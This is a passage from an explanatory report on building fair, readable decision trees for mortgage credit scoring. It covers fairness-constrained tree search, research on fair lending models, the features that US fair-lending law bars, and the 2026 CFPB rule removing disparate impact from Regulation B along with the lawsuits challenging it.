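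Both programs need data on which group each past borrower belonged to, so that they can measure the gap. But the lender can leave group membership out of the list of possible questions, so the finished tree contains no question about it.

### What the limit costs

Jo and colleagues compared their trees with more complex fair models on standard public datasets. At the same level of disparity, the trees were about 4.2 percentage points less accurate on new cases than the best complex models. This gap is the accuracy lost by using a small tree, not by making the model fairer. The trees also consistently reached almost equal treatment, which the other methods rarely did.

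How much a fairer tree costs the lender depends on whether the data offer a good substitute question. In the example above, cash reserves predict default nearly as well as the loan-to-value ratio, so asking about reserves instead costs the lender little. The two-leaf tree in the previous section had no such substitute. The only neutral way to equalise approvals was to approve everyone in the risky leaf as well, which would cost the lender $3.0 million.

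A tree with a small gap at one denial threshold can also have a larger one at another. If the lender in the new example lowered its threshold from 7% to 4%, it would refuse all the low scorers, because even their safer leaf has a default rate of at least 5%. The original tree and the one that splits on cash reserves would then approve the same people, 50% of group A and 68% of group B. A lender that expects its costs to change should check the gap at several thresholds.

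### Choosing among equally accurate models

A lender can also look for a fairer tree after the search. Since many small trees are almost equally accurate, it could take the best hundred from a program such as SORTD, measure the gap between groups for each, and pick the tree with the smallest gap. Lawyers and researchers call a model with similar performance and smaller group gaps a less discriminatory algorithm. The smallest of a hundred measured gaps is partly luck, like the riskiest of 20 occupations in the earlier example, so the lender should measure that tree's gap again on loans it did not use to choose the tree.

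Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, recommend starting the search by comparing different types of model before tuning the settings of any one type. They argue that this first step suits lenders without the resources for a large search. They apply Lee and Floridi's method of comparing trade-offs to 2021 HMDA data, with and without race as a feature. Those data don't include repayment, so the comparison can't show whether the fairer model would choose borrowers who repay.

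A 2024 study by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights group, and FairPlay, an algorithmic fairness company, had access to repayment records. In *Improving Mortgage Underwriting and Pricing Outcomes for Protected Classes through Distribution Matching*, Merrill, Jones and colleagues started with about 3.8 million American mortgages and built their models on those made between 2010 and 2016. They trained neural networks to predict outcomes such as delinquency, then trained counterparts with an added penalty that grows as the distribution of predictions for Black or Hispanic borrowers moves further from that for white borrowers. They tested the models on held-back loans from the same years as the training loans and on loans from 2015 and 2016.

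At the same accuracy, the penalty raised the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants, which is their approval rate divided by that of white applicants, by more than 13%. If a lender approved 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, the ratio would be 0.75. A 13% rise would bring it to about 0.85, which means approving about 68% of Black applicants if the white approval rate stayed the same. The study's summary instead describes a 13% reduction in the disparity, which could mean closing only 2.6 points of the 20-point gap. The size of the gain depends on which description is right.

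Merrill and colleagues had no information on declined applications, so they measured accuracy only among people whom lenders had approved. Kozodoi and colleagues found that this kind of test can be badly misleading. Merrill and colleagues call their findings preliminary and recommend repeating the study with declined applications included. Their penalty could use those applications because it compares two sets of predictions, which doesn't require knowing who repaid.

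Neither study tested the approach on a single tree that predicts default, with a limit on its gap. Both studies also involved staff of NFHA, which campaigns for lenders to use such models and is suing to restore the legal rule that encourages their use.

### Keeping the fairer model readable

The penalty in the 2024 study requires gradually adjusting a network's weights, which can't be done with a tree's yes-or-no questions. Medina-Olivares and colleagues use a similar penalty in FINDR, a partly readable model that combines an ordinary logistic regression with a neural network. The network is allowed to explain only what the regression can't. The penalty compares the groups' scores across their whole range, so it doesn't depend on one denial threshold.

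The regression, the readable part of the model, is useful for explaining refusals only if it drives the decisions. The researchers measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the regression, how often the regression alone would reach the same decision, and whether the regression and the network push scores in the same direction. When the network strongly affects the scores, a lender that based its refusal letters on the regression would sometimes give the wrong reasons.

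In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) adjust the features so that they no longer depend on sensitive traits, grow a tree on the adjusted features, and then translate its cut-offs back into the original units. They used Swiss records to grow trees that assign unemployed people to job programmes. Fairness improved substantially and average employment prospects fell only slightly. Some people gained and others lost, and most of these changes were among people with weaker ties to the labour market.

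The translation step would be a problem for an American lender. Suppose the adjusted feature is a borrower's rank within their own group, and the lender uses the tree to refuse the lowest 30% of each group. In the original units, that might mean a minimum credit score of 640 for one group and 690 for the other. The tree is easy to read and fair by its own measure, but it applies a different standard to each group.

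### What a mortgage tree may ask

Two federal laws limit the questions a tree can use. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers every kind of credit and bans discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or have used their rights under consumer credit law. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans. It doesn't list age or marital status, but it adds disability and familial status, which means having children under 18 in the household.

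Under CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of Regulation B, a lender may generally consider any information it obtains, as long as it doesn't use that information to discriminate on a prohibited basis. A tree can therefore split on credit score, loan-to-value ratio, debt-to-income ratio, cash reserves or loan term.

A tree may use the applicant's total income, but a lender can't discount income because it comes from part-time work, a pension or an annuity. The lender has to judge the reliability of such income from the applicant's own circumstances, not from statistics about a group. A split on "income from part-time work" would break this rule even if part-time workers in the loan records had defaulted more often.

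The Israeli study by Feldman and Gross is a useful test because the researchers chose its features without these laws in mind. The table covers the questions in their second tree that raise a problem, plus two features the program could have used.

| Feature | ECOA and Regulation B | Fair Housing Act |
|---|---|---|
| Age 32.6 or younger | Allowed only in a statistically sound scoring system | Not covered |
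| Three or more children | The lender may ask about dependents | Probably barred (familial status) |
| "Housewife" as a job status | Barred (sex and marital status) | Barred (sex) |
| "Religious student" as an occupation | Barred (religion) | Barred (religion) |
| Origin in Russia or Ethiopia | Barred (national origin) | Barred (national origin) |
| Marital status | The lender may ask but not split on it | Not covered |

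The tree's question about children is the hardest to judge. Under CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender may ask how many dependents an applicant has and how old they are, as long as it asks everyone alike. It may not ask about plans to have children, and Regulation B bars it from using statistics to predict who will have them. Those two bans concern future children, but the tree refuses people because of children they already have. CFPB's *I want to apply for a mortgage or home equity loan* says that mortgage lenders can't discriminate because of familial status. A lender could reply that it treats parents of one or two children like people with none, but that is a weak defence for refusing a family because it has a third child.

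The lender would have a better case if it counted the applicant's expenses for the children, which Regulation B lets it ask about. It would also probably lose little accuracy by dropping the question, since family size had only a small effect on arrears in Borochov and Portnov's study.

Lenders can ask about marital status on a mortgage application, and may need to know it where state law gives a spouse rights over the house, but they must judge married and unmarried people by the same standards. The rule on national origin is stricter. A lender may consider immigration status, including permanent residency, but not which country an applicant came from. None of the Israeli trees used origin, so their printed questions would comply with this rule.

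Reading the printed tree is not enough to check for barred features, because the printout may omit CART's stand-in questions. If origin was among the features, the program could use it in place of education when an applicant's education is missing, and nobody reading the tree would know. A lender should remove barred features from the data before growing the tree.

### The exception for age

Regulation B lets a lender use age as a predictor in a scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The CFPB sets four conditions for this:

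- The data come from creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
- The lender built the system to judge creditworthiness for its legitimate business interests.
- It used accepted statistical methods to develop and validate the system.
- It checks the system again periodically and adjusts it when predictions weaken.

A default tree can meet these conditions, since it applies fixed rules to applicants and is easy to recheck leaf by leaf. A tree that fails them counts as a "judgmental" system, and a lender using one can't base a decision directly on age. The Israeli tree would fail today because its data are from the 1990s. A lender may use a tree from elsewhere, but must validate it on its own loans once it has enough of them.

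The system also can't count age against anyone aged 62 or over, and must treat them at least as well as the most favoured younger group. The Israeli tree passes because it rates applicants on the older side of its age split as good. If it had refused everyone over 55 on that branch, it would have broken the rule even if those borrowers had defaulted more often.

In a larger tree, a lender should check every branch below an age question to make sure that no applicant aged 62 or over ends up in a worse leaf than a younger person with the same answers to every other question.

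### What changed in July 2026

Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact. A neutral rule can be unlawful under a disparate impact claim if it harms a protected group more than others. Until this year, Regulation B recognised both. A lender could defend a rule that had a disparate impact by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless another method would meet that need about as well with a smaller impact.

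If the groups in the example at the start of this section were races, a refused applicant could have used that test to argue that the lender should have chosen a different tree. The lender's most profitable tree has a gap of 14 points between the groups, while another tree has a gap of 9 points and earns $10,000 less out of $6.42 million.

The CFPB published a final rule on 22 April 2026, in force since 21 July, that removes this test from Regulation B, which now states that ECOA doesn't provide for it. A neutral question violates the regulation only if it works as a proxy for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied it to advantage or disadvantage people because of that trait. Under Regulation B, the lender in the example could keep its first tree unless it had chosen the questions for that purpose.

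According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the CFPB adopted its Regulation B rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The change followed an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to stop using disparate impact. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had told Congress it had already stopped. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the OCC has also removed disparate impact from its guidance.

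### The argument over the wording

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains that the bureau relies mainly on the text of ECOA. The Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, and the bureau finds nothing in those words about effects. It considers the older reading, that the Act does cover effects, a mistake that relied on legislative history. It also argues that liability for disparate impact may push lenders toward racial balancing that conflicts with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

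The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits, gives the critics' reply in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under employment law, and a Senate report on ECOA referred to that approach. Regulators have accepted such claims under ECOA since 1977, and Congress has amended the Act several times without ruling them out. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) adds that the bureau acknowledged it was overturning five decades of interpretation.

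Both sides have to address *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 case in which the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Court considered whether a law's text refers to the consequences of actions as well as people's mindset, and whether such claims fit the law's purpose. ECOA's purpose and history favour the critics, but its wording seems to favour the bureau. According to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor, ECOA lacks the language that usually supports such claims, and the Supreme Court may well agree with the bureau.

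Under *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts interpret statutes for themselves and don't have to accept the bureau's reading. An applicant can still sue a lender under ECOA and argue that the Act covers disparate impact. The decision would also have weakened the old rule, so the outcome depends more on the statute than on either version of Regulation B.

### The lawsuits so far

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. NFHA, the nonprofit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes BLDS as a provider of statistical analysis to lenders and others, and SolasAI as a software developer. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders have had to follow it since July. The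 last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027, so a ruling before then is very unlikely, and the losing side will probably appeal.

The second lawsuit began in Massachusetts on 29 October. Its plaintiffs are the National Urban League and an association of community development groups (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Both suits also challenge the rule's narrower ban on discouraging people from applying.

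### What still applies to mortgages

The change matters less for mortgages than for credit cards or car loans, because the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over home loans. HUD (2026) proposed in January to remove its regulation on how to judge such claims, and a later HUD notice still describes this as a proposal. Removing the regulation would not overturn the 2015 decision, but HUD might bring fewer cases, which would leave more enforcement to private plaintiffs and states.

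States have their own rules on disparate impact. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Illinois courts and agencies have also allowed disparate impact claims, according to Greenberg Traurig. In May, Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law, according to NCLC. In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and housing (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A lender that operates nationally would therefore have to keep testing its tree for disparate impact.

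A tree would make such a case easier to argue than most models. In the Wells Fargo litigation, the plaintiffs couldn't show which part of a system with 14,000 rules had caused the gap in approvals. With a small tree, an applicant's lawyer can point to one question, count the people in each group who were refused because of it, and regrow the tree without it. A list of trees that perform almost equally well would also show whether the lender had a fairer alternative. The same evidence could help a lender that had already chosen the fairest tree on the list.

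### Why separate thresholds are different

The lender with the two-leaf tree could also equalise approvals by approving extra people from group A alone. This would cost it about $1 million less than approving everyone in the risky leaf, because it would make fewer loss-making loans. But it would refuse people from group B with the same risk as the extra people it approves from group A.

If the groups are races, this is disparate treatment. Regulation B bars a lender from considering race in any aspect of a credit transaction unless another law permits it, and the Fair Housing Act bars it too. This ban predates the 2026 rule and also applies to the group-specific cut-offs that Bearth and colleagues' method produces.

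ECOA makes an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which help disadvantaged groups get loans they would otherwise be refused. The 2026 rule no longer lets for-profit lenders limit such a programme to people of a particular race or sex. The new restrictions don't apply to programmes run by nonprofit organisations.

The legality of fair tree search is less certain. It uses race to build the tree but not to judge applicants, so two people with the same answers always get the same decision. But Regulation B's definition of a credit transaction includes standards of creditworthiness, so an opponent could argue that choosing the tree's questions by their effect on racial groups is itself a use of race. The new wording on proxies covers an intention to advantage people as well as an intention to disadvantage them.

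A lender that switched from the loan-to-value question to the one about cash reserves could defend the switch by arguing that reserves predict default and are not a proxy for race. This defence seems strong, but no court has settled it under the new wording. The lender could face a claim for choosing the fairer tree or, under the Fair Housing Act or state law, for not choosing it.

Setting different limits for lower-income areas, as in Meursault and colleagues' study, is probably legally safer than setting them by race. Greenberg Traurig reports that the bureau still permits programmes aimed at particular places or income levels if they don't use protected traits directly. But if a lender drew the boundaries to follow race instead of income, the areas would be a proxy for race, and the ban on disparate treatment would apply.
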